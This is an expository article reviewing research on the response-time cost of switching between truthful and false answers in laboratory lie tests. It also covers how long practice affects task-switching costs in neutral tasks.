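# The cost of switching between truthful and deceptive answers after practice

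## How the cost of switching between truth and lies is measured

People who switch between honest and dishonest answers respond more slowly and make more errors just after each change than when they repeat the same kind of answer. Psychologists call this difference a switch cost. They have studied it mostly in neutral tasks, such as judging a figure's colour on one trial and its shape on the next, and much less often in lying. Whether practice removes the switch cost matters most for people who rarely lie, because each lie requires them to switch away from telling the truth and then back again.

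The usual instrument is the Sheffield lie test, in which people answer yes/no questions truthfully or falsely depending on a colour. Förster (2019), in *Searching for truth in dishonesty*, tentatively traces the name to the affiliation of Spence and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2001. In a later version, Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Lie*, asked students about things they had or had not done that day. A question such as "Did you drink water?" appeared in white on a black screen, with the labels YES and NO at the sides, both in blue or both in yellow. The student pressed "4" or "6" on the number pad. Suppose that for one student blue means truth, yellow means lie, "6" means yes and "4" means no. The correct responses are then:

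| | Blue labels: answer truthfully | Yellow labels: answer falsely |
|---|---|---|
| The student drank water | YES, key "6" | NO, key "4" |
| The student did not | NO, key "4" | YES, key "6" |

The experimenters had collected truthful answers to all the questions beforehand, so they knew which key was correct. They also varied what the colours and keys meant between students, so that a slow finger or a hard-to-read colour would not be mistaken for an effect of lying.

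A student could avoid forming false answers by treating yellow labels as a sign that the keys have swapped meanings, then answering every question truthfully on the reversed keys. To discourage such recoding, Van Bockstaele and colleagues mixed in catch trials, on which the word "yes" or "no" replaced the question and the student had to press the key with that meaning, whatever the colour of the labels. Anyone who had mentally swapped the keys under yellow would tend to press the wrong one. Catch trials made up 36 of the 180 trials in a block. They complicate a study of switching, since a question that comes straight after a catch trial follows neither a truth nor a lie.

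### Four kinds of trial

To answer under either colour, a person must hold ready the right task set, which is the goal and rules for one task, here "answer truthfully" or "answer falsely". A repeat trial requires the same task as the trial before it, and a switch trial requires a different one. The switch cost, *s*, is the extra time or errors on switch trials compared with repeat trials of the same task. Monsell (2003), in *Task switching*, attributed it partly to carry-over from the previous task and partly to the time people need to change task sets.

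With two tasks, every question that follows another question falls into one of four cells. The response times below are invented, in milliseconds.

| | After a truth | After a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1,000 (repeat) | 1,080 (switch) |
| Lie | 1,260 (switch) | 1,160 (repeat) |

A switch cost is the response time for an answer that follows one of the other kind minus the response time for an answer that follows one of the same kind. The switch cost into lying is 1,260 − 1,160 = 100 ms, and the switch cost into truth is 1,080 − 1,000 = 80 ms. The lie effect is the average response time for all lies minus the average for all truths, regardless of the previous trial. If all four cells contain equally many trials, these averages are 1,210 ms and 1,040 ms, so the lie effect is 170 ms.

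The cost of switching to a lie is the response time for a lie that follows a truth minus the response time for a lie that follows another lie, which here is 100 ms. Subtracting the response time for a truth that follows a truth instead gives 260 ms, but this includes the 160 ms difference between repeated lies and repeated truths, which would exist without any switching.

The relation between the quantities is simple enough to write down:

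lie effect = (repeated lie − repeated truth) + *p* × (switch cost into lying) − *q* × (switch cost into truth)

*p* is the fraction of lie trials that are switches, and *q* is the fraction of truth trials that are switches. In the invented data both are one half, which gives 160 + 50 − 40 = 170. When the two switch costs are equal and *p* equals *q*, the switching terms cancel and the lie effect contains no switch cost. Balanced tests seem to come close to this, since Debey, Liefooghe and colleagues (2015) found switch costs of equal size in both directions in *Lie, truth, lie*.

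The same subtractions work on error rates, and a careful study reports both, since people can buy speed with mistakes.

### Mixing costs and residual costs

Repeat trials are themselves slower in a block that mixes two tasks than in a block with only one. That slowing is the mixing cost, *m*. If the same person took 930 ms per answer in a block of nothing but truths, the mixing cost for truth would be 1,000 − 930 = 70 ms. (Some authors call this a global switch cost and reserve "local" for *s*, a usage that *A systematic review of task-switching in healthy older adults* records.)

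Early experiments measured the mixing cost and the switching cost together. They compared blocks in which the task changed on every trial with blocks in which it never changed. *Beyond Feature Binding* points out that the mixed blocks also make heavier demands on memory and attention. In the invented data, a truthful answer would take 1,080 ms in a strictly alternating block and 930 ms in the all-truth block. The 150 ms difference is made up of a 70 ms mixing cost and an 80 ms switching cost, but this design cannot separate them.

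Strobach, Wendt and Janczyk (2018), in *Multitasking*, describe the two arrangements that allow switch costs to be separated from mixing costs. The tasks either follow a fixed pattern with built-in repeats (AABBAABB) or come in random order, with a cue marking the task on each trial. The Sheffield lie test is normally cued. It gives a switch cost but no mixing cost, because it normally has no block of only truths or only lies.

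The colour also tends to appear with the question, which leaves no time to prepare, so the measured switch cost includes any part that preparation could have removed. The part that remains even when people have ample time to prepare is called the residual switch cost. According to *Does preparation generate the cost of task switching?*, researchers commonly interpret it as a limit on what preparation can do. To measure it for lying, an experimenter has to announce "lie" or "truth" well before the question. In one experiment in *When deception becomes easy*, Van Bockstaele, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015) showed such a word for one second on half the trials, but their analysis did not separate switches from repeats, so it gives no residual switch cost.

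### Why a smaller lie effect need not mean a smaller switch cost

Most research on practised lying reports only the lie effect. Suppose that a person with the invented response times trains for a week. Two of the many possible outcomes are:

| | Before | All lies 100 ms faster | Both switch costs 80 ms smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth after truth | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truth after lie | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,000 |
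| Lie after lie | 1,160 | 1,060 | 1,160 |
| Lie after truth | 1,260 | 1,160 | 1,180 |
| Lie effect | 170 | 70 | 170 |
| Switch cost into lying | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Switch cost into truth | 80 | 80 | 0 |

If every lie becomes 100 ms faster, the lie effect drops by more than half but the cost of switching stays the same. The cost of switching can also fall almost to zero without changing the lie effect, so an experimenter who recorded only the lie effect would misjudge the cost of switching in both cases.

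The lie effect can also change while all four cells stay as they were. If one answer in four is a lie and the order is random, three quarters of the lies are switches but only one quarter of the truths. The formula gives 160 + 75 − 20 = 215 ms. If three answers in four are lies, it gives 160 + 25 − 60 = 125 ms. The person has learned nothing in between; the experimenter has only moved the switch trials from one side of the subtraction to the other. (This is one candidate explanation of the truth proportion effect, the finding that the lie effect grows when most answers are truthful and shrinks when most are lies.)

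In one of the 2015 experiments, Van Bockstaele and colleagues made the scored trials alternate strictly between lies and truths and excluded the first trial of each run, so every scored answer was a switch. The 121 participants took an average of 1,467 ms to lie and 1,387 ms to tell the truth. These data show a lie effect, but the switch cost can't be calculated because there were no repeat trials for comparison.

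### Three things called practice

In this literature, "practice" refers to at least three activities, and a person can do a lot of one and little of another.

Someone can repeat particular lies, as a suspect does who gives the same false account to the police, a lawyer and a court, and may come to simply remember the false answers. Someone can also lie often about many different things, so that lying becomes the usual task. Or someone can switch often between truth and lies, which is the only one of these that directly exercises the change from one task set to the other.

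The training phase of *Learning to Lie* used two sets of questions. Students in the group that lied frequently always lied on the first set. On the second set they lied half the time and told the truth half the time, so they lied on 75% of the questions overall. Because the first set had them repeat particular lies, the second set is the one that shows whether lying often helps with questions that students have not got used to answering one way.

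Leaving the catch trials aside, the students who practised lying most had less practice at switching than the controls did. In a random sequence with 75% lies, the chance that two neighbouring questions require different tasks is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%, compared with 50% in the control group, which had equal numbers of truths and lies. This kind of experiment is therefore a good deal more useful for testing whether lying gets easier than whether switching does. To test switching, an experimenter would keep truths and lies in equal number, have people switch for a long time, compare the four cells early and late, and preferably finish with new questions, so that memorised answers could not be mistaken for better switching.

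### How large the lie effect is

The best estimate of the ordinary lie effect comes from *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 114 earlier studies with 3,307 participants. Each study used a computer to time the same people telling truths and lies. In the 90 studies that reported average response times, lies took 115 ms longer than truths. In the Sheffield lie test alone, lies took 180 ms longer (95% confidence interval 151 to 209 ms).

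The effect was *d* = 1.256, where *d* is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across people. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 1.049. That is still large. If the individual differences followed a bell curve, about 85% of people would be slower when lying. No study in the main analysis found that people were significantly slower when telling the truth.

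The size of the lie effect varied widely between studies. Studies with more trials did not have reliably smaller lie effects, which hints that a longer session does not reduce the effect, but this evidence is weak because the studies differ in many other ways. Participants can also distort the result on purpose, for example by slowing down when they tell the truth. In a separate analysis of 17 studies in which people were told how the test worked or how to beat it, the lie effect shrank to a *d* of 0.128, which was not significantly different from zero. If a group's lie effect disappears after training, the group may therefore have become better at lying or only slower at telling the truth. Researchers need to examine the averages for truths and lies separately to tell which happened.

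These figures combine switch and repeat trials, so none of them is a switch cost. Suchotzki and colleagues describe the lie effect as more than a switch cost.

### What instructed lying leaves out

Two earlier meta-analyses of interviews had found almost no difference in response time between lying and telling the truth (*d* of 0.02 and 0.13). Suchotzki and colleagues attribute this to poor measurement, with stopwatches, few answers per person and no pressure to respond quickly. This is plausible, but interviews also differ from lie tests in ways other than how response time is measured, and they accept that the effect may not carry over to face-to-face interviews.

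A typical lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead someone. In the Sheffield lie test, the false answers mislead nobody, because the experimenter has ordered them and knows they are false. Förster explains that correct honest and dishonest responses also have the same, mostly neutral, consequences. Researchers design the test this way because a difference in speed might come from the reward if lies were rewarded more than truths, and because the experimenter would often not know which answers were lies if people chose when to lie.

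In the theory of Walczyk and colleagues (2014), lying has four steps: the truth comes to mind, and the person decides whether to deceive, constructs the lie, and delivers it. In the Sheffield lie test, the colour determines whether the person lies, and constructing the lie amounts to picking the other of two keys. A switch cost from this test therefore reflects changing a response rule on command. It does not include deciding to deceive, inventing a story, or keeping that story straight in front of a listener.

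These omissions could make the estimate too low, because deciding freely whether to lie and inventing the lie presumably take time. They could also make it too high, because a person who plans to lie in a conversation often knows well in advance that the moment is coming, whereas a participant finds out only when the labels turn yellow. For a planned lie, the residual switch cost would be more relevant, and it should be smaller than the cost the standard test measures.

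## What long practice does to switch costs in neutral tasks

Most experiments on truth and lies lasted a single session, so they cannot show whether a switch cost survives weeks of practice. A few researchers have trained people for much longer on neutral tasks, with fairly consistent results. Practice shrinks the switch cost, in some cases to 20 ms or less, but usually doesn't eliminate it. Psychologists disagree about why some cost remains, and whether the same is likely for lying depends on the reason.

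### Why switching costs time

One view is that a person who changes task has extra work to do. They have to bring the new goal to mind, turn their attention to whatever matters for it, and load the rules that connect what they see with what they press. On a repeat trial all of this is already in place. Psychologists call the extra work task-set reconfiguration. Practice should speed it up, and advance warning should let people finish it before the stimulus appears, so someone with long practice and plenty of time to prepare should show almost no switch cost. (Some versions of the view make an exception for a last step that can begin only when the stimulus arrives. That would leave a small residual cost.)

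Carry-over explanations attribute the delay to the previous task, whose task set is still active and competes with the new one. The person may also have had to suppress the new task while doing the old one, and the suppression takes time to wear off. Preparation helps only to the extent that these effects fade during it. People who practise switching practise both tasks, so practice strengthens the competing task as well as the required one. If carry-over is the main cause, some switch cost should remain even after very long practice.

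The stimulus itself may also bring back the wrong task. When people perform a task on a stimulus, they store the two together in memory, and the same stimulus can later retrieve that task whether or not they want it. Advance warning cannot prevent this, because the stimulus has not yet appeared. Practice that uses the same stimuli for both tasks could add more of these memories. The remedy would be to give each task its own stimuli, but in lie tests the same student answers "Did you drink water?" truthfully under one colour and falsely under the other.

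All three explanations can be true together, and Monsell's account already combined two of them. Dreisbach, Goschke and Haider (2006) also point out in *The role of task rules and stimulus–response mappings in the task switching paradigm* that the delay on switch trials might equally be a benefit on repeat trials, because the task set just used is still active. Subtracting repeat-trial times from switch-trial times gives the same number either way. If the difference is a repetition benefit, a "persistent switch cost" only means that people continue to benefit from repetition, and there is little reason to expect practice to change that.

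### People who trained for thousands of trials

Some of the interest in long practice came from work with monkeys. In *Executive control and task-switching in monkeys*, Stoet and Snyder (2003) found that rhesus monkeys had relatively low switch costs but a lot of interference between tasks, the reverse of the usual human pattern. They suggested that differences in brain anatomy might explain this. But laboratory monkeys also practise far more than human volunteers do, so in 2007 Stoet and Snyder had four people complete 23,000 trials each. The switch cost did not disappear. Grange and Juvina, in *The effect of practice on n–2 repetition costs in set switching*, report that it shrank in the two participants who were naive to the experiment and grew slightly in the two who were not. Four people are too few to estimate how much practice usually helps, but their results show that 23,000 trials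 do not always eliminate the switch cost.

In *On the minimization of task switch costs following long-term training*, Berryhill and Hughes (2009) used a new training regimen to reduce the switch cost further, to about 20 ms. They taught people two ways of assigning the same stimuli to the same keys. The cost remained even when people had several seconds' notice of the switch. Berryhill and Hughes conclude that reconfiguration cannot be the whole cause, since several seconds should be ample time to complete it. They also infer that nobody can eliminate the residual cost, but a training programme of finite length cannot prove that. After ten months without practice, people switched as fluently as before.

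Strobach, Liepelt and colleagues (2012) give the most detailed account of a training programme in *Task switching: effects of practice on switch and mixing costs*. Their 16 participants switched unpredictably between two very easy tasks. In the visual task, a circle appeared on the left, in the middle or on the right, and participants pressed the matching key. In the auditory task, they heard a low, middle or high tone. Half answered by saying "one", "two" or "three", and the other half pressed keys. Nobody needed a cue, because the stimulus itself showed which task to do. Over eight sessions, each person did about 2,400 trials in single-task blocks and about 4,600 in mixed blocks, with cash bonuses for speed and accuracy.

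From the second session to the eighth, the average response time on repeat and single-task trials fell from 446 to 287 ms. Error rates rose from 4.5% to 6.9% over the same period, so people gained some of their speed by being less accurate. The mixing cost disappeared whichever way people answered the tones, falling from 5 to −6 ms in the visual task and from 23 to −7 ms in the auditory task. A negative value means that repeat trials in mixed blocks had become slightly faster than single-task trials. The switch cost shrank but did not disappear.

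Berryhill and Hughes had found the same combination of a small switch cost and no mixing cost after training. The switch costs that remained in the two experiments were between 6 and 20 ms, on tasks that a trained person completes in about 300 ms. Answering a question in a lie test takes well over a second, so the 20 ms figure should not be applied to lying. The general pattern might still apply, with people learning to keep two tasks ready without measurable delay but still losing a little time whenever they switch between them.

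The experiment with circles and tones also helps narrow down the causes. A circle never required the tone task, so seeing one should not have brought that task to mind. A switch cost still remained, so retrieval by the stimulus cannot be its only source. However, every switch in this experiment was also a change from seeing to hearing or back, and Strobach, Liepelt and colleagues accept that meeting the same kind of stimulus twice in a row may by itself speed people up. Some of the remaining cost may therefore be unrelated to task sets.

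### A much larger sample, and a model of what practice changes

Laboratory training studies are small because they are expensive. Steyvers, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *A large-scale analysis of task switching practice effects across the lifespan*, avoided this problem by using records from Lumosity, an online platform for cognitive training. In the game they studied, leaves point in one direction and move in the same or another direction. The colour of the leaves and a label show which of the two to report. One sample covered the adult age range and played for up to 60 sessions. Other samples included the platform's most active users, who played thousands of sessions.

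In the sample that played up to 60 sessions, players were slowest and least accurate immediately after a switch, then improved over the next few repeat trials. With practice, they became faster overall and improved less after the second trial of a run, but they still slowed down on the switch trial in every age group. This makes it unlikely that the persistent costs in the laboratory were peculiar to a few volunteers. Because the cue appeared together with the leaves, these data do not show how much of the cost people could have avoided by preparing.

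Steyvers and colleagues then fitted a model that combines reconfiguration with carry-over. Each task has a level of activation, which moves part of the way towards a target value on every trial:

new activation = old activation + rate × (target − old activation)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rate is 0.75 and the target activation is 1 for the relevant task and 0.2 for the irrelevant one. The cue has just changed from "moving" to "pointing". The pointing task's activation rises from 0.2 to 0.8 on the switch trial and to 0.95 on the next, while the moving task's activation falls from 1 to 0.4 and then to 0.25. The model multiplies the evidence for each direction by the activation of the task it belongs to. If the leaves point up and move down, "up" has a weight of 0.8 against 0.4 for "down" on the switch trial, and 0.95 against 0.25 on the next. The model therefore reaches the correct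 answer more slowly and less reliably just after the switch.

The model allowed practice to change either task's activation. When Steyvers and colleagues fitted it to the data, practice raised the activation of the relevant task and made it available sooner, but had little effect on the irrelevant task. This is roughly what one would expect if practice speeds up reconfiguration for the new task but leaves most of the carry-over from the old one in place. These activations are model estimates, and a model that located the effects of practice elsewhere might divide the improvement differently.

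When the leaves pointed and moved in the same direction, both tasks required the same key and accuracy was close to perfect. The errors came mostly from trials on which the two tasks required different keys. Every question in a lie test has this conflict, because the truthful and false answers are always on opposite keys. If practice fails to remove the leftover activation of the previous task, truth and lies are an unfavourable pair of tasks to switch between.

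### Which parts of the cost practice removes

The ordinary switch cost may combine several effects that respond differently to practice. In most cued experiments each task has one cue, so the cue changes whenever the task does. Mayr and Kliegl (2003), in *Differential Effects of Cue Changes and Task Changes on Task-Set Selection Costs*, gave each task two cues, so that the cue could change while the task stayed the same. A large part of the total switch cost came from the change of cue. Practice and preparation both reduced that part, but neither reduced the additional cost of changing the task.

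Switch costs may fall with practice because people get quicker at working out what the cue means, rather than better at switching. The Sheffield lie test has the same ambiguity, since each participant sees one colour for truth and one for lies. An experimenter could resolve it by using two colours for truth and two for lies.

Practice also seems able to remove the part of the switch cost that comes from suppressing the previous task. Researchers measure this suppression with three tasks, comparing sequences in which a person returns to a task after one other task (ABA) with sequences in which the person comes to a task they left longer ago (CBA). People are usually slower in ABA sequences, and the common explanation is that they suppressed task A when they left it and the suppression has not yet worn off. Grange and Juvina had nine people search for one of three kinds of oval, as a cue instructed,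 for about 6,100 trials over five days. The extra time in ABA sequences fell from 41 ms in the first session to 13, 10, 5 and finally 1 ms.

Their explanation is a model in which the activation of a memory depends on how often and how recently a person has used it, minus a short-lived inhibition:

activation = ln(Σ *t*ⱼ^−*d*) − inhibition

Here *t*ⱼ is the time since the *j*-th use of the memory, and *d* sets how quickly the effect of each use fades. Every use adds a term to the sum, so the total grows with practice. The inhibition depends only on the most recent use, so it does not grow with practice and matters less as the total increases. Grange and Juvina also had to let practice strengthen the link between each cue and its target before the model fitted the data satisfactorily.

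The experiment contained no immediate repeats, so it could not directly measure the ordinary switch cost. But if lingering suppression can disappear within five sessions while switch costs remain after eight, suppression is unlikely to explain the lasting part of the cost. Continued activation of the previous task is still a better explanation.

The gains from practice seem to carry over only partly to new tasks. In *Training and transfer effects in task switching*, Minear and Shah (2008) trained people to switch between cued tasks in random order, then tested them on tasks they had not practised. The mixing cost was smaller on the new tasks, but the switch cost showed no consistent improvement. People had apparently learned something general about handling two tasks together, but had not become better at switching itself. Berryhill and Hughes also found signs of rather specific learning,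 as a transfer test suggested that their participants had come to associate particular stimuli with particular keys.

This makes it doubtful that a person with a job full of interruptions would have smaller switch costs than anyone else when alternating between truth and lies. If practice helps, it is more likely to be practice with those two tasks.

### Preparation and readiness to switch

People who know that a switch is coming lose less time to it, but they still lose some. In their 2010 review, *Control and Interference in Task Switching*, Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues report substantial switch costs even when tasks follow a fixed order that people know in advance, and robust costs when people choose the next task themselves. The second finding is relevant to lying outside the laboratory, where people choose when to lie instead of following a colour cue.

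Elchlepp, Best and colleagues, in *Shifting attention between visual dimensions as a source of the task switch cost*, call it puzzling that warning people of a switch reduces the cost without eliminating it. As their title indicates, they trace part of the cost to shifting attention from one visual feature to another, such as from colour to shape. Truthful and false answers both depend on reading the same question and the same colour, so these attention shifts should contribute little to the cost of switching between them.

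Preparing for a task can cause a switch cost on the next trial even if the person never performs the task, but the effect does not appear reliably. Researchers study it with trials that show a cue and end before any stimulus appears. In experiments published in 2025, researchers first matched these trials closely to ordinary ones in length and frequency, and found no significant slowing on the next trial. Slowing appeared mainly when people had little time to prepare, and it wore off sooner than the slowing after a completed task. The researchers propose that a switch cost has at least two sources, one in processing the cue and one in performing the task. On that view, a person who intended to lie but did not would have a smaller switch cost when returning to the truth than a person who told the lie.

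Researchers have also tested whether switching makes the next switch easier. Smaller switch costs after a switch than after a repeat would suggest that it does, but in the sequence ABA the person returns to a task they did only two trials ago, so the advantage might come from leftover activation of A. To address this, Mendl, Bratzke and Dreisbach, in *Task switching promotes switch readiness* (2026), presented tasks in pairs and let participants choose when to end the pause between pairs. One task was to judge whether a number was above or below 153, and the other was to judge whether a letter was closer to A or to Z.

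Pairs allow a sharper comparison, between the last A in the sequence BB–AA and the last A in BA–AA. If leftover activation matters most, the last A should be faster in BA–AA, because the person has done A more often. If people adopt a general readiness to switch or to repeat, it should be faster in BB–AA, because a repetition follows a repetition. Mendl and colleagues designed the sequences so that leftover activation would balance out on average.

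In their first two experiments, a switch in one pair reduced switch costs in the next pair and made people more likely to switch when they had a choice. The third experiment changed to new tasks between pairs and measured only switch costs. The result was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant. The fourth experiment, which focused on voluntary switches, found significant transfer to new tasks. Together, the experiments provide decent evidence for a readiness to switch that is not tied to one pair of tasks, but weaker evidence that it lowers the switch cost on unfamiliar tasks.

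These effects occur from one pair of trials to the next within a session of about 35 minutes, not over long training, so they do not conflict with Minear and Shah's finding that training brought no consistent improvement in the switch cost on new tasks. A person can be readier to switch just after switching and lose that readiness after a run of repeats. If the same is true of honesty, a long stretch of truthful answers would leave a person poorly prepared to lie, however much they had practised.

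### Why returning to the easier task usually costs more

Switching to the easier of two tasks usually produces a larger switch cost than switching to the harder one. People who speak two languages lose more time when they switch to their stronger language than to their weaker one. People also lose more time switching from naming the ink colour of a word to reading the word than switching the other way, even though reading is much easier.

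Allport and colleagues' classic explanation, from 1994, is that adjustments made for one task carry over to the next. To name the ink colour, a person has to boost colour naming and suppress reading, because they would otherwise read the word. Both adjustments interfere when the task switches to reading. Switching from reading to colour naming leaves less to undo, because people don't have to suppress colour naming to read.

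Yeung and Monsell showed that the asymmetry in switch costs depends on how strongly the tasks interfere. They printed the words in black on coloured rectangles and delayed the word slightly, which made it easier to attend to the right feature. The asymmetry then reversed, with a larger switch cost for colour naming. Their model explains both patterns by the strength of each task, the boost it keeps from recent use, and how much deliberate control a person applies.

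Schneider and Anderson proposed instead that a difficult trial uses up mental resources and leaves fewer for the next trial, whether or not the task changes. Barutchu, Becker and colleagues (2013), in *The Role of Task-Related Learned Representations in Explaining Asymmetries in Task Switching*, doubt this, because asymmetries also appear across long gaps, during which resources should recover. In their own first experiment, 26 adults saw additions and subtractions in random order. In one condition they judged whether the answer was right. In the other they ignored the numbers and reported only whether the sign was a plus or a minus. The average response times, in milliseconds, were:

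| | Repeat | Switch | Switch cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an addition | 1,367 | 1,423 | 56 |
| Checking a subtraction | 1,511 | 1,537 | 26 |
| Reporting a plus sign | 564 | 597 | 33 |
| Reporting a minus sign | 575 | 585 | 10 |

Subtraction is harder than addition, so the larger cost for returning to addition is the usual asymmetry. The lower half of the table shows an asymmetry about as large when people reported the signs, even though reporting a plus sign is no easier than reporting a minus sign and the rule never changed. Barutchu and colleagues suggest that people have learned since childhood to associate the minus sign with harder work, and that this association alone is enough to produce the asymmetry. With 26 participants, the similarity of the two asymmetries is only approximate, but the result is still hard to explain by the difficulty of the task people were doing.

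For truth and lies, the usual asymmetry would mean a larger switch cost for returning to the truth, since truth is the easier and more habitual answer. If Barutchu and colleagues are right, this would hold even in a test where lying was no harder, as long as people had learned to associate lying with effort. But Debey, Liefooghe and colleagues found equal switch costs in both directions, so truth and lies differ in some way from the standard case.

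### Rules and memorised answers

All of this assumes that people are switching between tasks, which many experiments don't require. If a test uses only eight stimuli, each with one correct key, a person could memorize the eight pairs and ignore the rules, so they would have nothing to reconfigure when the task changes.

Dreisbach and colleagues tested this directly with eight German words, four in red and four in green. For red words, the correct key was left if the word began with a consonant and right if it began with a vowel. For green words, it was left for an animal and right for anything else. Because each word always had the same colour and the same correct key, people could ignore the rules and memorise the key for each word. To make memorising easy, the experimenters introduced two words at a time over the first four blocks, then ran two more blocks with all eight.

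The 60 students saw the same words and pressed the same keys, and differed only in what they knew about the rules. Twenty learned the rules at the start, twenty heard about them in passing after the fourth block, and twenty never did. None of the students without the rules worked them out. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 60 other students and longer words. The table shows where responses were reliably slower after a change of colour.

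| | Blocks 2 to 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the rules from the start | Yes, from block 3 (first experiment) or block 2 (second) | Yes | Yes in the first experiment, no in the second |
| Learned the rules after block 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Never learned the rules | No | No | No |

The students who never learned the rules had no measurable switch cost in their response times, although they saw just as many "switches" as everyone else. They did make more errors on switches in the second block of the first experiment. Dreisbach and colleagues think they were still learning that a new colour did not always mean a new key. With short words, students who knew the rules from the start were also much slower overall. They used the rules even though memorising would have served them better.

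The students who learned the rules late had already memorised the right keys, and nobody asked them to change their method. Nearly all of them said afterwards that they had not used the rules on purpose. A switch cost still appeared, then vanished in the next block. Dreisbach and colleagues suggest that the colour, which had meant nothing before, now activated a task set automatically.

In a companion experiment in *Implicit Task Sets in Task Switching?*, Dreisbach, Goschke and Haider had people practise eight words and then gave them eight new ones. Those who knew the rules showed a switch cost and slowed down when the new words appeared, while those who did not know the rules showed neither effect.

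A switch cost seems to arise when a person represents what they are doing as two tasks, not merely when an observer would describe it that way. Dreisbach and colleagues suggest another explanation of the monkeys' low switch costs along these lines, that the animals may have memorised the correct response to each stimulus and never switched tasks in the human sense. This explanation now looks better than practice alone, since 23,000 trials did not abolish the cost in people.

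A training study should finish with new stimuli. If the switch cost disappears after weeks of practice with the same few stimuli, people may have memorised the answers and stopped switching between tasks.

This conclusion is limited because the "absent" switch costs come from groups of twenty, in which a cost of a few milliseconds could easily go unnoticed. Each word also had only one correct key, whereas in a lie test the correct key for a question depends on the colour. Forrest and colleagues (2014) studied this harder arrangement by telling people to memorise the response to each combination of cue and stimulus. Some switch cost remained even though these people did not need task rules. Memorising may therefore reduce the switch cost without eliminating it when the same stimulus requires different answers at different times.

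A person with a small stock of rehearsed lies could in principle store each question with its false answer and retrieve that answer without applying any rule. A new question has no stored answer, so the person has to apply a rule by finding the truth and then departing from it. Even a rehearsed lie may carry some switch cost, because its teller still knows that it is false, and the students who learned the rules late began to show a switch cost as soon as they knew what their memorised answers had in common.

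## Experiments that alternate honest and dishonest answers

Two research groups, one in Ghent and one in Würzburg, have measured what happens when people alternate between truth and lies, and both found a switch cost. Their results differ on whether it is the same size in both directions. The last Würzburg experiment suggests that most of it comes from having to give the opposite of the right answer, which people can do without being dishonest.

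### Equal costs in both directions

Debey, Liefooghe and colleagues ran two experiments for *Lie, truth, lie*. Participants answered yes/no questions about things they had or had not just done in the laboratory in the first experiment, and about neutral facts from their own lives in the second. In both, they were slower and made more errors after switching between telling the truth and lying, and the effect was equally large in either direction.

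The first experiment probably shares its data with *Suppressing the truth as a mechanism of deception* (Debey, Ridderinkhof and colleagues, 2015). According to a footnote in *Lie, truth, lie*, the two papers' results differ slightly because outliers were handled differently. The second experiment in the suppression paper also used questions about laboratory activities and began each block with a warm-up question so that the researchers could analyse switching as well.

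In that experiment, 36 students each did ten of twenty small tasks, such as throwing a ball or drawing a triangle. In 640 scored trials, they then answered questions such as "Have you thrown a ball?" Each of the twenty questions came up 16 times with the instruction to lie and 16 times with the instruction to tell the truth. The order was random, so the instruction changed on about half the trials. The next question followed 300 ms after each answer. Among the 34 students in the analysis, lies took about 140 ms longer than truths on average.

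Equal switch costs are surprising, because the cost is usually larger when people return to the easier of two tasks. An experiment of this size could miss a modest difference, so failing to find one doesn't show that the costs are equal. Debey, Liefooghe and colleagues probably tested for equality directly, because *Lie, truth, lie* cites work on Bayesian *t*-tests, which can measure the evidence that two averages are equal. They also found the same result with two kinds of question, which strengthens the finding.

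### Lying as truth-telling plus one more step

They explain the equal switching costs by proposing that people retrieve the true answer before they lie. To answer "Are you a student?" falsely, a student first retrieves "yes" and then changes it to "no". Telling the truth requires only the first step.

People naming ink colours have to suppress reading and are slow to return to it. A person who lies, by contrast, has to use the truth, so there should be little suppression to undo when the next question calls for a truthful answer. The account therefore explains why returning to the truth is not especially slow. It does not guarantee equal delays in both directions, which also require that dropping the second step to tell the truth take about as long as adding it to lie.

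The evidence for the two steps comes mainly from experiments by Debey, De Houwer and Verschuere in *Lying relies on the truth* (2014). They used the logic of a 1977 study in which Seymour showed people the names of seasons in coloured ink and asked for the season opposite to the one the colour suggested. Yellow stood for summer, so the right response to yellow ink was "winter". People gave it more easily when the printed word was SUMMER than when it was WINTER, apparently because they had to think of summer first and the printed word helped or hindered them at that stage.

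Debey and colleagues applied the same idea to lying. The words "Are you (a)" stayed on the screen, and each trial added the word that completed the question, such as "student". Participants lied or told the truth depending on the colour of that word. The same distractor (YES, NO or a row of hash signs) appeared directly above and below it, and participants were supposed to ignore it. When a student had to lie about being a student, NO matched the required answer and YES matched the true one. NO should therefore have helped if people produced the false answer directly, and YES should have helped if they thought of the true answer first.

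The first experiment had 26 students. Their average response times and error rates were:

| | Hash signs | Distractor gives the true answer | Distractor gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the truth | 1,078 ms, 8.0% | 1,094 ms, 8.1% | 1,145 ms, 9.6% |
| Lying | 1,263 ms, 13.3% | 1,289 ms, 11.2% | 1,311 ms, 15.6% |

People who were lying responded 22 ms faster and made 4.4 percentage points fewer errors with the true answer beside the question than with the false answer they were trying to give.

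The comparison with hash signs supports the account less well. Lies took 26 ms longer with the true answer on the screen than with hash signs, so the true answer did not speed up lying relative to a meaningless distractor. Debey and colleagues reply that hash signs are a poor baseline because they are neither words nor possible responses and may be easier to ignore. This is reasonable, but without that baseline the experiment shows only that people lie faster with the true answer on the screen than with a false one.

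In the second experiment, the distractors gave the true answer on 75% of trials for one group and on 25% for the other. People tend to pay more attention to a distractor that is usually helpful. The 49 students in the analysis lied faster with true distractors than with false ones, by 71 ms in the 75% group and 11 ms in the 25% group. The 11 ms difference was not significant, although that group also made significantly fewer errors with true distractors.

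The design also helps to rule out a simpler explanation, that people attended to the distractors because these often named the correct key. If the proportion of true distractors was the same on truth and lie trials, distractors in the 75% group named the correct key on 75% of truth trials and 25% of lie trials, or half of all trials. In the 25% group, these percentages would be reversed and the total would again be half. The distractors would then have been equally useful for choosing a key in both groups. They gave the truth more often in the 75% group, so the larger effect there suggests that people were using the truth even when they lied.

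Each question appeared 24 times in the first experiment, and students lied in answer to it an average of 12 times. The distractor effect suggests that they generally still thought of the truth when lying, rather than just repeating a memorised false answer, at least with so few lies per question.

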